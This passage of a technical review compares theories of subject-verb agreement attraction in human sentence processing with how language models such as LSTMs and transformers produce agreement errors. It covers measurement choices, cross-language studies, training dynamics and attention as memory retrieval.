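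| Condition | S(r) | Predicted errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 0 | 3% | 2% |
| SP | 1.60 | 14% | 14% |
| PS | about 22 | almost 0% | 4% |
| PP | about 24 | almost 0% | 3% |

The model matches the data for singular heads partly because it was fitted to much of the same kind of data. It predicts too few errors after plural heads because it has no source of ordinary slips. In a better test, Eberhard and colleagues kept the fitted values fixed and predicted verb number in 11 conditions from other experiments. The predictions correlated with the data at 0.98. With the same values and a small extension, the model also predicted the pronouns people chose in tag questions, such as "didn't it?" or "didn't they?", with a correlation of 0.97.

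Marking and Morphing predicts a number asymmetry in error rates but not in the agreement gap. If "is" and "are" are the only options, the equation gives an agreement gap, in natural logarithms, of 3.42 in SS and 1.82 in SP, a drop of 1.60. The gap also drops by 1.60 from PP to PS, but from about 20.4 to about 18.8, where the risk of an error is still negligible. A researcher who looked only at the gap could therefore wrongly reject the theory because they found no asymmetry there.

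The choice of measure also affects the argument about correct verbs. Replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets" makes "are" about 11 percentage points more likely and "is" 11 points less likely, but the surprisal of "are" falls by 2.1 bits while that of "is" rises by only 0.2. If reading time follows surprisal, a theory that attributes errors to a faulty subject number predicts a large effect at wrong verbs and a tiny one at correct verbs. The reading-time objection to this theory holds only if the slowdown depends on how often readers perceive a mismatch. Surprisal doesn't explain the judgment data in the same way, because acceptance rates aren't logarithmic.

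Since the attractor's weight depends on structure, a middle noun should attract more errors than a last noun, and extra adjectives should have no effect. Errors should also increase when the speaker has several things in mind. "The label on the bottles" brings several labels to mind, which raises the predicted error rate from 14% to 21% when the model uses its fitted value of 0.48 for ambiguous cases. The attractor's own meaning shouldn't matter, so a singular group noun such as "choir" shouldn't attract errors as a plural does. When Eberhard and colleagues let the attractor's meaning contribute, the model fitted the data worse.

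Brehm and colleagues list several failures of the theory. It doesn't explain why irregular plurals attract the verb less than regular ones do, it can't handle agreement with more than two options, such as Slovak gender, and it has trouble with attractors outside the subject phrase. Eberhard and colleagues do allow number to spread from elsewhere in the sentence, with less influence from farther away. This fits Dutch sentences in which a plural object attracts the verb, since Franck and colleagues report that such objects interfere less than nouns inside the subject phrase. But it doesn't fit as well with "The musicians who the reviewer praise", where attraction was about as strong as in "the key to the cabinets".

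### Cue-based retrieval

In cue-based retrieval, the subject's number is stored correctly, and errors arise when the reader looks for the subject again. Lewis and Vasishth (2005), in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*, built their theory on a general model of human memory. A simplified version of the procedure for "The key to the cabinets are" is:

1. Store "key" with the features subject and singular, and "cabinets" with non-subject and plural.
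2. On reading "are", search memory with two cues, subject and plural.
3. Add activation to each noun for every cue it matches.
4. Retrieve the noun with the most activation.

The activation of noun i is:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j × S_ji + noise, where S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

B_i is the activation the noun already has, which fades with time since its last use. W_j is the weight of cue j, and the weights usually add up to 1. S_ji is the strength of the link between a cue and a noun that matches it. It starts from a maximum, S, which Lewis and Vasishth set at 1.5, and shrinks as the "fan" grows, meaning the number of items that match the same cue. The noise varies from one retrieval to the next. With two equally weighted cues, and leaving out B_i and the noise, the nouns receive these amounts:

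| Sentence | Cues | "key" | "cabinet(s)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet are | subject, plural | 0.75 | 0 |
| The key to the cabinets are | subject, plural | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The key to the cabinets is | subject, singular | 1.50 | 0 |
| The key to the cabinet is | subject, singular | 1.15 | 0.40 |

In the second row the nouns tie, so if they start out equally active, noise determines which one the reader retrieves, and it is "cabinets" about half the time. The tie also makes retrieval faster on average. Engelmann, Jäger and Vasishth (2019), in *The Effect of Prominence and Cue Association on Retrieval Processes*, explain this as a race between the two nouns. Suppose their retrieval times average 400 and 420 milliseconds, each with a standard deviation of 75. The shorter of the two times then averages about 367, because either one can happen to be short. If the second averages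 520 instead, it is seldom the shorter, and the average is about 393.

The last two rows imply that a plural attractor should make a correct verb faster to read, the opposite of what percolation predicts. "Cabinet" shares the singular cue with "key", which leaves less activation for "key". Retrieval time is F × e^−A, and with Lewis and Vasishth's F of 0.14 seconds it rises from 31 to 44 milliseconds. Engelmann and colleagues varied the model's settings widely, and the direction of this effect never changed. They then compared the model's predictions with a meta-analysis of 77 experimental comparisons covering agreement and related constructions. The agreement studies supported the speed-up at wrong verbs but gave no clear evidence of the effect at correct verbs, perhaps because many of the studies were small.

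Wagers and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the problem. Readers might predict the verb's number in advance and search memory only when the verb doesn't match, so a correct verb triggers no search. Or they might search at every verb but almost never retrieve a partial match when a full match is available. In the second version, Wagers and colleagues treat plural as a feature and singular as its absence. This also explains the number asymmetry, because "is" in "The keys to the cabinet is" supplies no number cue for "cabinet" to match.

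Retrieval easily explains errors like "The musicians who the reviewer praise", because a noun only needs to match a cue, wherever it is in the tree. It has more trouble explaining the effects of distance. If a noun has been used once, doubling the time since then lowers its activation by 0.35. Adding adjectives between "key" and "cabinets" should therefore weaken "key" relative to "cabinets" and cause more errors, but Bock and Miller detected no increase. Retrieval also needs an extra assumption to explain why middle nouns cause more errors than last nouns. Wagers and colleagues suggest that phrases higher in the tree are more active because people process them more often as they attach modifiers.

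A speaker choosing a verb can't use that verb's number as a cue. For speech, Wagers and colleagues describe a proposal by Badecker and Lewis (2007) in which the search uses grammatical category, case, and a cue that matches any noun explicitly marked for number. The last cue favours plural attractors without requiring a plural verb.

Case provides another test, because a noun whose form rules it out as a subject should match fewer cues. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) describes a German experiment in which plural attractors caused more errors with the article "die", which can mark a subject, than with "den", which can't mark a plural subject. But ambiguous case made no difference in Turkish or Armenian, and ambiguous forms caused fewer errors in French.

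### Distorted memory of the subject

Both Percolation and Marking and Morphing give the subject phrase a faulty number. More recent theories apply this idea to readers' memories. *Representation distortion contributes to agreement attraction in comprehension* (2026) summarises a model by Keshev and colleagues (2025), in which readers link each meaningful part of a word to a position in the sentence. The plural ending of "cabinets" belongs to a position similar to that of "key", and links to similar positions interfere with each other. A reader may then remember "keys", and "are" will seem correct.

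This theory and retrieval predict different memory errors. People who retrieved the wrong noun should think that the cabinets were rusty, whereas people with a distorted memory should think that several keys were. When Patson and Husband (2016) asked questions such as "Was there more than one key?", readers wrongly said yes more often after a plural attractor. Paape and colleagues (2021) found that the attractor also affected memory for the subject's number in Eastern Armenian, but the verb's number did not affect how often people named the attractor as the subject.

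These findings favour distortion but don't show when it happens. An ungrammatical verb also makes people more likely to misremember the subject's number, so readers may partly revise their memory to fit the verb. If so, further markers of the subject's number should reduce attraction, a prediction that *Representation distortion contributes to agreement attraction in comprehension* makes and its experiments partly support. Distance matters in this theory only if it changes how similar the positions are. To explain the number asymmetry, the theory must assume that plural endings interfere more than singular forms do.

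The weak point is again the prediction that a correct verb should be harder to read after a plural attractor. *A computational evaluation of feature distortion and cue weighting in sentence comprehension* (Yadav, 2023) examined 17 datasets in four languages, and estimates of this effect ranged from about 50 milliseconds slower to 25 milliseconds faster. Of the seven models it compared, the best predictions came from one in which plural marks sometimes percolate to the subject and the reader then searches this distorted memory. At a correct verb, these two processes change reading time in opposite directions, which could explain why the effect is so often near zero.

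### Candidate computations in a transformer

Psycholinguists designed these theories for people, so any translation into a transformer is a hypothesis. Three differences limit what can carry over:

- Information flows only from left to right, so any distorted copy of the subject's number must sit at "cabinets" or later.
- The model predicts the verb before receiving it, so "are" can't supply a plural cue. Badecker and Lewis's version for speech is therefore the closer analogy. A search that starts at a wrong verb could affect only the words after it.
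- The same input always gives the same probabilities. An error that a person makes on 14% of occasions has to become a graded preference or a difference between sentences.

The table gives one possible translation of each theory, for a verb that immediately follows the attractor.

| Theory | What the model would store, and where | How it would use this to predict the verb | Where the attractor would enter |
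|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest noun | each noun's number, at that noun | read the number already present at the last position | directly, as the last position |
| Percolation | one number for the whole subject, at "cabinets" or later | select the matching verb form | it replaces the subject's number in some sentences |
| Marking and Morphing | each noun's number, at that noun | add the numbers, with a large weight for the head noun | it adds a small amount in favour of "are" |
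| Cue-based retrieval | each noun's number and grammatical role, at that noun | an attention head at the last position looks for the subject | it takes some of the attention weight from "key" |
| Distorted memory | a copy of the subject's number, at "cabinets" or later | read the copy whenever the subject's number matters | it alters the copy before the model uses it |

Some of these hypotheses predict different results from interventions. Under Marking and Morphing, changing the number of either noun should shift the agreement gap by a fixed amount, and changing both should shift it by the sum of the two amounts. Percolation predicts a switch between singular and plural, with few values in between. If a distorted copy causes the errors, a later pronoun that relies on that copy should tend to be wrong in the same sentences as the verb.

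Marking and Morphing is harder to distinguish from retrieval. An attention head that puts a tenth of its weight on "cabinets" also adds a small plural contribution to a sum, so both descriptions could fit the same component. Both explanations predict that this weight depends on the noun's place in the structure, but only retrieval predicts that it also depends on features such as case or plural marking.

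Training is another possible explanation, because a language model learns all its weights from text. Haskell, Thornton and Macdonald (2010) note that theories such as Marking and Morphing leave the role of experience open. Brehm and colleagues cite a count in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, in which 21% of phrases with a singular noun followed by a plural one took a plural verb. Many were phrases like "a lot of postcards", which normally take a plural verb. A model could learn a number asymmetry from such phrases whichever of these computations it uses.

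### Which contrasts separate the theories

Comparing SP with SS can't distinguish the theories, because they all predict the same result. The correct-verb contrast can help distinguish them in human readers, but it is of little use for a language model's output, because surprisal alone can make the effect larger at the wrong verb, as in the Marking and Morphing example.

| Contrast | Nearest noun | Percolation | Marking and Morphing | Cue-based retrieval | Distorted memory | What it separates |
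|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP against SS | more errors in SP | more errors in SP | more errors in SP | more errors in SP | more errors in SP | nothing |
| Attraction in SP against PS | equal | SP only | larger in SP for errors, equal in the agreement gap | larger in SP if plural is the favoured cue | larger in SP if plurals interfere more | nearest noun from the others |
| Adjectives between the nouns | no change | no change | no change | more errors | no clear prediction | retrieval from percolation and Marking and Morphing |
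| Middle against last noun (SPS, SSP) | more errors in SSP | more errors in SPS | more errors in SPS | more in SPS with an extra assumption | depends on similarity of positions | nearest noun from percolation and Marking and Morphing |
| Attractor before the subject ("The musicians who the reviewer") | none | little or none | weak at most | attraction | attraction possible | retrieval from percolation |
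| Attractor whose case rules it out as subject | no change | no change | no change | less attraction | no clear prediction | retrieval from percolation and Marking and Morphing, in some languages |
| Plural attractor, correct singular verb | slower reading | slower reading | slower, but only slightly if time follows surprisal | faster or unchanged | slower reading | retrieval from the others in people, but not in a language model's output |
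| What readers misremember | no clear prediction | the subject's number | no clear prediction | which noun was the subject | the subject's number | retrieval from percolation and distorted memory |

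## Measuring a model's errors and comparing them with people's

When a person completes "The key to the cabinets", the verb they choose is either right or wrong. A language model gives only probabilities, so researchers have to decide which ones count as errors. The same model can show a large attraction effect or none at all, depending on that decision.

### From probabilities to error rates

The simplest rule, forced choice, is to compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" and count an error if the wrong form is more probable. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used it in 2016 in an early study of agreement in neural networks. Forced choice doesn't measure how strong the preference is. If changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" cuts the odds in favour of "is" from 32:1 to 4:1, the model still makes no error under this rule.

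Arehalli and Linzen (2020), in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, kept the size of the preference by calculating the wrong form's share of the two probabilities:

P(error) = P(wrong form) / (P(correct form) + P(wrong form))

This gives 20% for "cabinets" and 3% for "cabinet". If G is the agreement gap in bits, the share is 1 / (1 + 2^G), so the two measures carry the same information on different scales. As Arehalli and Linzen point out, the share is the error rate of a model that draws one verb at random according to its probabilities. Forced choice picks the verb that would come up more often over many draws. A speaker in an experiment answers once, so the share is the better counterpart of a human error rate.

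Two models can also give the wrong verb nearly the same average share but differ in their forced-choice error rates. Suppose one model gives the wrong verb a 20% share in every SP sentence, while another gives it 99% in a fifth of the sentences and 1% in the rest. Both average about 20%, but under forced choice the first model makes no errors and the second makes errors in 20% of the sentences. Something about those particular sentences produces the second model's errors, so a circuit has to reproduce the errors in the same sentences. The gap's variation between sentences is therefore worth reporting along with its average.

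A researcher can also let the model write whole endings and score them by Bock and Miller's rules. This imitates the speech experiments most closely, because the model can pick any verb or add more words before it. But it is inefficient. If "is" has a probability of 0.20 after "The key to the cabinets" and "are" has 0.05, only a quarter of the endings would begin with either verb, and 5% would be errors.

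Sampling settings also affect the error rate. Temperature, for example, is a constant that divides all the logits before the softmax. Halving it doubles the agreement gap, which would cut the 20% error rate to about 6%. Sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged only if the temperature is 1 and no unlikely words are filtered out.

The usual measure for reading experiments is surprisal, but researchers differ on which words to include. Von der Malsburg and Padó used only the verb, whereas Arehalli and Linzen averaged over every word in the sentence. That average includes the attractor, and "cabinets" may be more or less surprising than "cabinet" for reasons unrelated to agreement. Subtracting the grammatical version's surprisal from the ungrammatical version's removes this difference, since the two are identical up to the verb.

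| Human task | Closest measure in a model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken completion | wrong form's share, or sampled completions | speakers may choose verbs that don't show number |
| Choosing between "is" and "are" | wrong form's share, or forced choice | forced choice misses any shift too small to reverse the preference |
| Self-paced reading | surprisal at the verb | people often slow down one word later |
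| Acceptability judgment | surprisal of the wrong form compared with the correct one | people's bias towards "acceptable" has no direct counterpart |

Asking a model whether a sentence is acceptable differs from measuring the probabilities it assigns, because the answer also depends on how the model handles the question. Hu and Levy (2023) argue that such prompts can't replace direct measurements.

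### Choosing verbs and models

"Is" is more common in text than "are", but for other verbs the plain form ("admire") is more common than the form with -s. A model that prefers common words will therefore lean towards the singular in one case and the plural in the other. This can create a number asymmetry that has nothing to do with attractors. Suppose a model decides by adding three amounts: 3 bits in favour of the head noun's number, 2 bits in favour of the attractor's, and 1 bit in favour of the more common verb form. Its error rates would be:

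| Verb pair | SS | SP | PS | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is / are | 1.5% | 20% | 50% | 5.9% |
| admires / admire | 5.9% | 50% | 20% | 1.5% |

The attractor always moves the agreement gap by 4 bits, but the error rates show the human pattern, with more attraction in SP than in PS, for the content verb and the reverse for "is/are". An asymmetry in error rates is therefore better evidence when it appears with "is" and "are", where frequency favors the opposite pattern. With content verbs, a researcher should check that the asymmetry also appears in the gap.

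Tokenization can also complicate the comparison, because a model's vocabulary may contain "admire" as a single token but split "admires" into two. The probability of a split word is the probability of its first token times that of its second given the first, so its surprisal is the sum of the two surprisals. Averaging them instead can make the wrong form look more probable. If "admire" has a surprisal of 6 bits and the two parts of "admires" have 4 and 3, "admire" is more probable (6 bits against 7), but averaging would favor "admires" (3.5 against 6). If the split is "admire" plus "s", the probability of the first token includes the cases where "s" follows, and the researcher has to subtract those to get the probability of the plural verb.

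Even the sum may be biased against split words. Von der Malsburg and Padó cite work by Lesci and colleagues (2025) showing that models tend to assign a lower probability to a word when it is split. They therefore repeated their analysis without split verbs and got the same pattern. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), which tests text-only models and models that also process images, avoids the problem by using 180 verb pairs in which every form is one token.

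Base models have learned only to predict text, while instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests, which changes their probabilities. A bare sentence beginning is also an odd input for a model trained for conversation. For these reasons, von der Malsburg and Padó used only base models. They chose sizes between 124 million and 4 billion parameters because earlier studies had found that models in this range match reading times better than smaller or larger ones. Testing a circuit requires measuring errors in the same model, and with the same input format, in which the circuit was found.

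Finally, the results need to be reported by condition. A model that always prefers "is" gets SS and SP right and the other two conditions wrong. A model that always agrees with the nearest noun gets SS and PP right and the other two wrong. Both have an average accuracy of 50%.

### Attractor number and accumulation

Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, adapted the human task to match the model's. They showed 384 people sentence beginnings from Bock and Cutting's experiment and asked them to choose between "is" and "are". One group had unlimited time, while the other two saw the words one by one and had 1.5 seconds to choose. The models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that process one word at a time and carry information forward in fixed-size vectors. Linzen and Leonard trained them on about 1.27 million sentence beginnings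 from Wikipedia to predict only whether the next verb was singular or plural.

People and networks both made more errors when the nouns differed in number, and more in SP than in PS. But people also chose the wrong verb about 7% of the time when the nouns matched, which the networks never did on the sentences analysed. Before this comparison, Linzen and Leonard had removed 5 of the 32 items that the networks failed in every condition, mostly because of rare words. A circuit test needs the same check, since a model that doesn't encode whether a noun is plural will make errors unrelated to attraction.

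The networks and people differed most on relative clauses. The networks made far more errors after "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers" than after "The demo tape from the popular rock singers". The smaller networks' error rate reached 30% in their worst condition. People made slightly more errors after the prepositional phrase than after the relative clause, but this difference was reliable in only one of the three versions of the task.

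A second experiment tested whether two attractors cause more errors than one. It used sentence beginnings such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees" and had 122 participants after exclusions. A plural "worms" raised people's error rate, but a plural "trees" made no reliable difference, whether or not "worms" was also plural. In the networks, however, two plural attractors caused more errors than one.

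Like people, the networks were affected more by "worms" than by "trees", but apparently for a different reason. In people, this pattern probably reflects how close each noun is to the head noun. Linzen and Leonard then gave the networks sentences with the two phrases swapped, as in "the bird near the trees that eats the worms". If closeness also explained the networks' errors, "trees" should now have caused them. Instead, "trees" had no effect, and the networks' overall error rate more than doubled. The networks seemed to have learned that relative clauses are usually short, so they treated a noun as a possible subject if it came soon after "that" and the verb came soon after the noun. This rule also produced the human-like pattern in the original order.

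*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* states that errors generally increase with the number of attractors in both people and models. The evidence supports this well for models, but not for people. In Franck and colleagues' English data, the error rate was 15.6% with a plural middle noun alone and 13.1% when the last noun was plural too. A model whose errors increase with each added attractor therefore differs from people, at least in these structures.

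Arehalli and Linzen also used LSTMs, but trained them to predict the next word, on 80 million words of Wikipedia. They ran five such networks on the materials of six human experiments:

| Human finding | Networks |
|---|---|
| More attraction from prepositional phrases than from relative clauses (Bock and Cutting) | same direction |
| More attraction from the middle noun than from the last (Franck and colleagues) | reversed |
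| Verb tends to match the nearer noun in "the boy or the girls" (Haskell and MacDonald, 2005) | same direction |
| More plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles" than after "the gang near the motorcycles" (Humphreys and Bock, 2005) | no reliable difference |
| More attraction from "sat near the girls" than from "sat the girls" (Parker and An, 2018) | no reliable difference |
| Attraction from "musicians" in "the musicians who the reviewer praise", but none with a correct verb (Wagers and colleagues) | attraction with both verbs, larger with the wrong one |

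Arehalli and Linzen count three of the six human effects as captured by the networks, but the six are not equally good tests. Researchers dispute whether people show the difference between phrases and clauses, so matching it is weak evidence that the networks make errors as people do. The advantage of the middle noun is much better supported, and it is the only effect the networks reversed. The networks' larger effect at wrong verbs may come from the use of surprisal, which magnifies changes in the probability of unlikely words.

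The two LSTM studies also had conflicting results. Networks trained only to predict verb number made more errors with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases, whereas those trained to predict every word made fewer. Arehalli and Linzen suggest that the training task may explain the difference. If so, architecture alone doesn't determine which errors a network makes, and researchers can't assume that one model's results apply to another.

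### Distance from the verb

Unlike the networks in those two studies, a transformer has direct access to every earlier word, so distance may not affect it in the same way. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023) varied the attractor's distance from the verb while keeping sentence length the same. The attractor, "journalists", is next to the verb in "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs" but separated from it by two words in "The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs". A third type of sentence had no second noun.

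People saw the words one at a time and judged whether each sentence was grammatical. The main analysis excludes 20 of the 54 participants because they did too poorly. The researchers tested GPT-Neo by forced choice. They also tested a version of T5 trained to correct grammar, which could judge whole sentences, as the participants did.

Both models and people made more errors when the attractor was close to the verb. With close attractors, the models' accuracy fell nearly to chance, while people mostly gave the right answer. In people, a mismatch between the nouns affected the error rate when the attractor was close (p < 0.001) but not reliably when it was far (p = 0.14). These two separate tests are weaker evidence that the effect of mismatch depends on distance than a direct test of the difference would be.

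Distance also seemed to affect people and T5 for different reasons. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that people benefited when a close noun made an error easier to notice, as in "the happy young journalist climb", where the last two words clash. T5 did not benefit from this. Its accuracy fell when the last two words fitted together, as in "the happy young journalists climb", even though the subject was the singular "writer". Averaging over the two kinds of sentence would have shown only that both people and models are sensitive to distance.

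The human result is hard to reconcile with the evidence from speech, where the middle noun causes more agreement errors even though it is farther from the verb. In these sentences, moving the attractor closer to the verb also moved it away from the head noun, which should have weakened its effect. The task may explain the difference, because participants were looking for errors and received feedback after every sentence. Until someone repeats the contrast with spoken sentence completion, the effect of distance from the verb is a poor test of how humanlike a circuit is.

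### Prepositional phrases and relative clauses

The broadest recent comparison is by von der Malsburg and Padó. Earlier studies of transformers, including Ryu and Lewis (2021) and Bazhukov and colleagues (2024), had mostly reported a good match with people. But many tested a single model, often only on prepositional phrases and only in the conditions where people show attraction. Von der Malsburg and Padó asked whether models also show no attraction where people show none.

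They took their sentences from Wagers and colleagues' experiments. The first set had 192 sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", and the second had 384 like "The marines who the officer want to promote". Each set had eight conditions, crossing the number of the subject, the number of the attractor and the correctness of the verb. They measured surprisal at the verb in eleven transformers from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma-3 families. They tested each model separately and also ran regressions over all of them, treating models as participants.

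The regressions give the average change in surprisal, in bits, when the attractor's number differs from the subject's:

| Subject | Verb | Prepositional phrase | Relative clause | Change in human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | correct | −0.1 | +0.1 | none reliable |
| singular | wrong | −2.4 | −0.9 | faster |
| plural | correct | 0.0 | −0.8 | none reliable |
| plural | wrong | −0.4 | −0.5 | none reliable |

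With prepositional phrases, the models come close to the human pattern. In all eleven, the wrong verb "were" had lower surprisal after "slogan on the posters" than after "slogan on the poster". The reduction of 2.4 bits makes "were" about five times as probable. Nine models also showed a small effect at wrong verbs after plural subjects. Reading experiments have not found this effect, but few have tested this condition, and two studies of sentence production did find it.

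The models' results do not match people's for relative clauses. Most models showed attraction at the wrong verb after a singular subject, but the XGLM models did not. Ten of the eleven assigned lower surprisal to the correct verb when the attractor mismatched a plural subject, as in "The marine who the officers want". No theory of attraction predicts that a mismatching noun makes a correct verb easier. No model reproduced the whole human pattern, and the effects present differed between model families. Larger models did not match people more closely. Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process this kind of grammar.

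That conclusion concerns surprisal, and the agreement gap gives a somewhat different picture. Subtracting the surprisal of the correct verb from that of the wrong one, using the same regression estimates, gives these average gaps in bits:

| Structure | Subject | Attractor matches | Attractor mismatches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | singular | 7.2 | 5.0 | −2.3 |
| Prepositional phrase | plural | 5.6 | 5.3 | −0.3 |
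| Relative clause | singular | 3.7 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Relative clause | plural | 7.3 | 7.6 | +0.3 (not reliable) |

Measured by the gap, relative clauses show attraction after singular subjects but not plural ones, as in people. The odd result for "The marine who the officers want" also largely disappears, because the singular "marine" makes both "want" and "wants" less surprising. The cause seems to affect how well the model predicts the verb overall more than how it chooses between the two forms. Human readers don't show the odd result, so it is still evidence against these models as accounts of reading, but weaker evidence against them as models of agreement. A circuit for agreement would not have to explain it.

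This more favourable reading has limits. The figures are averages over models that disagreed with one another. The regressions let models differ in their overall surprisal but not in the size of their attraction effect, which makes the averages look more certain than they are. The verbs also differ between the two structures. The sentences with prepositional phrases use "was" and "were", while those with relative clauses use content verbs, which are harder to predict (11.2 bits of surprisal against 5.5 when the verb is correct). Testing relative-clause sentences with "was" or "were" would help separate the effect of structure from that of the verb.

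The gaps are also evidence about how the models might compute agreement. With prepositional phrases, a plural attractor after a singular subject shrinks the gap by 2.3 bits, but a singular attractor after a plural subject shrinks it by only 0.3 bits. If a model added a fixed amount for each noun's number, as the formula in Marking and Morphing does, the two reductions would be equal. A preference for the more common verb form can't explain the difference either, since it would shift the matched and mismatched gaps by the same amount.

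Even with prepositional phrases, the models are much less prone to error than speakers. A gap of 7.2 bits corresponds to a 0.7% chance of the wrong verb, and one of 5.0 bits to about 3%. In speech, people produce the wrong verb about 2% and 14% of the time, respectively. A sentence with either of these gaps would count as correct under forced choice.

### Larger models and other languages

This problem grows as models improve. In *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023) found that larger versions of T5 handled agreement better, especially with singular subjects. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a large model that outperforms people on almost all sentences in which one clause with subject-verb agreement is nested inside another.

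*Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (2026) examines a wider range of difficult sentences in models up to GPT-5. It compares each difficult structure with a simpler version of the same sentence. People and most models do worse on the difficult version. The difference disappears in the weakest models, which do badly on both versions, and in the strongest, which do well on both. GPT-5 still got only 46.8% right on garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong analysis, compared with 93.7% on the other structures.

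These results don't measure attraction directly, but they suggest that a strong model will make few forced-choice errors unless the sentences are hard. The agreement gap can reveal attraction even when the model makes no errors. Researchers who want both to observe errors and to find a circuit are likely to choose a small open model or sentences with longer subjects.

Evidence from other languages is thinner. Táboas García and Wanner, in *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, tested 25 models on more than 5,000 examples in Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, to find out which kinds of agreement are hardest for which models. Turk and Neu come closer to the human experiments. They tested whether a plural attractor lowers the surprisal of a wrong plural verb more when the case of one of the nouns is ambiguous, using a small GPT-2-style model for each of four languages.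 In English, German and Russian, the noun that varies is the attractor, whose form either could or could not also mark a subject. In Turkish it is the head noun, whose ending either looks like an accusative or can only mark a subject. The changes are in the units they report:

| Language | Ambiguous form | Unambiguous form | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | more attraction from ambiguous forms |
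| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | more attraction from ambiguous forms |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | more from ambiguous forms; reversed for some nouns |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | no difference |

In English, for both the model and people, "gardens" in "the statue in the elves' gardens" attracts the verb far more than the possessive "elves'" does. The German model shows attraction but no clear sign of the difference between "die" and "den" found in people, although Turk and Neu list German among the successes in their abstract. The Turkish results are consistent with the lack of a difference in people, but the standard errors are larger than the effects, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

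The sharpest test is in Russian, where the genitive singular "večerinki" (of the party) looks exactly like the nominative plural (parties), while the genitive plural "večerinok" does not. Slioussar (2018) found that people make more errors after the genitive singular than after the genitive plural, apparently because the singular looks like a plural subject. In the model, the difference between the two was close to zero. Turk and Neu suggest that chance resemblances between forms affect models less than they affect people, or that models rely more on the surrounding syntax. They note similar partial results in Bazhukov and colleagues' study.

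### How attraction arises during training

The same model can show attraction for different reasons at different times. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett tracked agreement during the training of the PolyPythia models, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The developers had trained each size from ten different random starting points and saved copies throughout training. The test sentences had a prepositional phrase, as in "The athlete near the bikes knows", and some came from Bock and Cutting's materials with "is" and "are". Michaelov and Arnett scored each condition by forced choice.

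With "is" and "are", the models went through three phases:

1. They almost always preferred "is", the more common form. Accuracy was high in SS and SP, and low in PS and PP.
2. Between about 128 and 512 training steps, they began to follow the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply in PP but not in PS, and fell sharply in SP.
3. Accuracy improved in all four conditions.

The plain form of content verbs is more common, so the pattern was reversed. The models first preferred "know" to "knows", and the drop in the second phase came in PS. Verbs split into two tokens went through the same phases but generally later, which makes sense if the models learn from longer and longer stretches of text. To predict the second token of "admires" from the noun before it, a model has to look back two tokens instead of one. Average accuracy showed little of these phases and mostly rose, starting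 at around step 256 to 512.

In the second phase, the models show a strong attraction effect, getting SS right and often getting SP wrong. A table listing which verb forms tend to follow which nouns would produce the same result without representing the subject, so testing only these two conditions can't show that the models make errors as people do. Testing PS helps reveal the heuristic, because a model that follows the nearest noun makes many errors there too, while people make few. Michaelov and Arnett describe their study as exploratory and leave open whether the models rely on pairs of adjacent words or on something more general.

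This reliance on nearby words may persist in some constructions. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) examines errors that remain late in training. It attributes errors in agreement across a relative clause to pairs of adjacent words, because the wrong verb agrees with the noun next to it, while the correct verb has to agree with a noun farther back.

However, adjacent words can't explain all attraction in fully trained models. In von der Malsburg and Padó's sentences with prepositional phrases, the word before the verb was always an adverb such as "unsurprisingly", which isn't marked for number, and the models still showed an effect of 2.4 bits. In "The marines who the officer want", the nearest noun, "officer", agrees with the correct verb, "wants", yet most of the models also showed attraction. These models must be using information about an attractor farther back in the sentence.

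Even then, the model may be using a different mechanism from people. It could be adding up the numbers of several nouns, attending to the wrong noun, or reading a distorted copy of the subject's number. It could also have learned the errors themselves. People write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are rusty", some of these end up in training text, and a model that predicts text well should give the wrong verb a higher probability where writers tend to use it. von der Malsburg and Padó raise this possibility for their own results. Learning the errors from text could produce a human-like error profile whatever the model's internal mechanism. Even a model that always represents the subject's number correctly could raise the probability of "are" only because writers sometimes use it there.

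## Comparing attention weights with human memory retrieval

Some researchers have looked inside language models for something like human memory retrieval. Attention is the obvious candidate because an attention head compares one word's query with every earlier word, much as a reader in cue-based retrieval compares a verb's cues with the nouns in memory.

### Queries as cues

*Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (Ryu and Lewis, 2021) drew this parallel for agreement. The query corresponds to the verb's cues, each earlier word's key vector to a stored item's features, and its value vector to the content retrieved. Both processes compare the cues with all the stored items at once. Psycholinguists choose cues such as "subject" and "plural" by hand, whereas a language model learns its queries and key vectors from predicting the next word.

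Here is an example with invented scores. Suppose the query for "are" gives a word 2 points for being the subject and 1 point for being plural. After the softmax, the weight on "key" in "The key to the cabinets are" is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73. Leaving out all the other words:

| Sentence | Score of "key" | Score of "cabinet(s)" | Weight on "key" | Weight on "cabinet(s)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet are | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
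| The key to the cabinets are | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

If the values code singular as −1 and plural as +1, the head returns −1 for the first sentence and −0.46 for the second. In Lewis and Vasishth's theory, a reader retrieves one noun, sometimes the wrong one. The head instead returns the same mixture of both nouns every time, so treating the 0.27 weight on "cabinets" as a 27% chance of retrieving it is an extra assumption.

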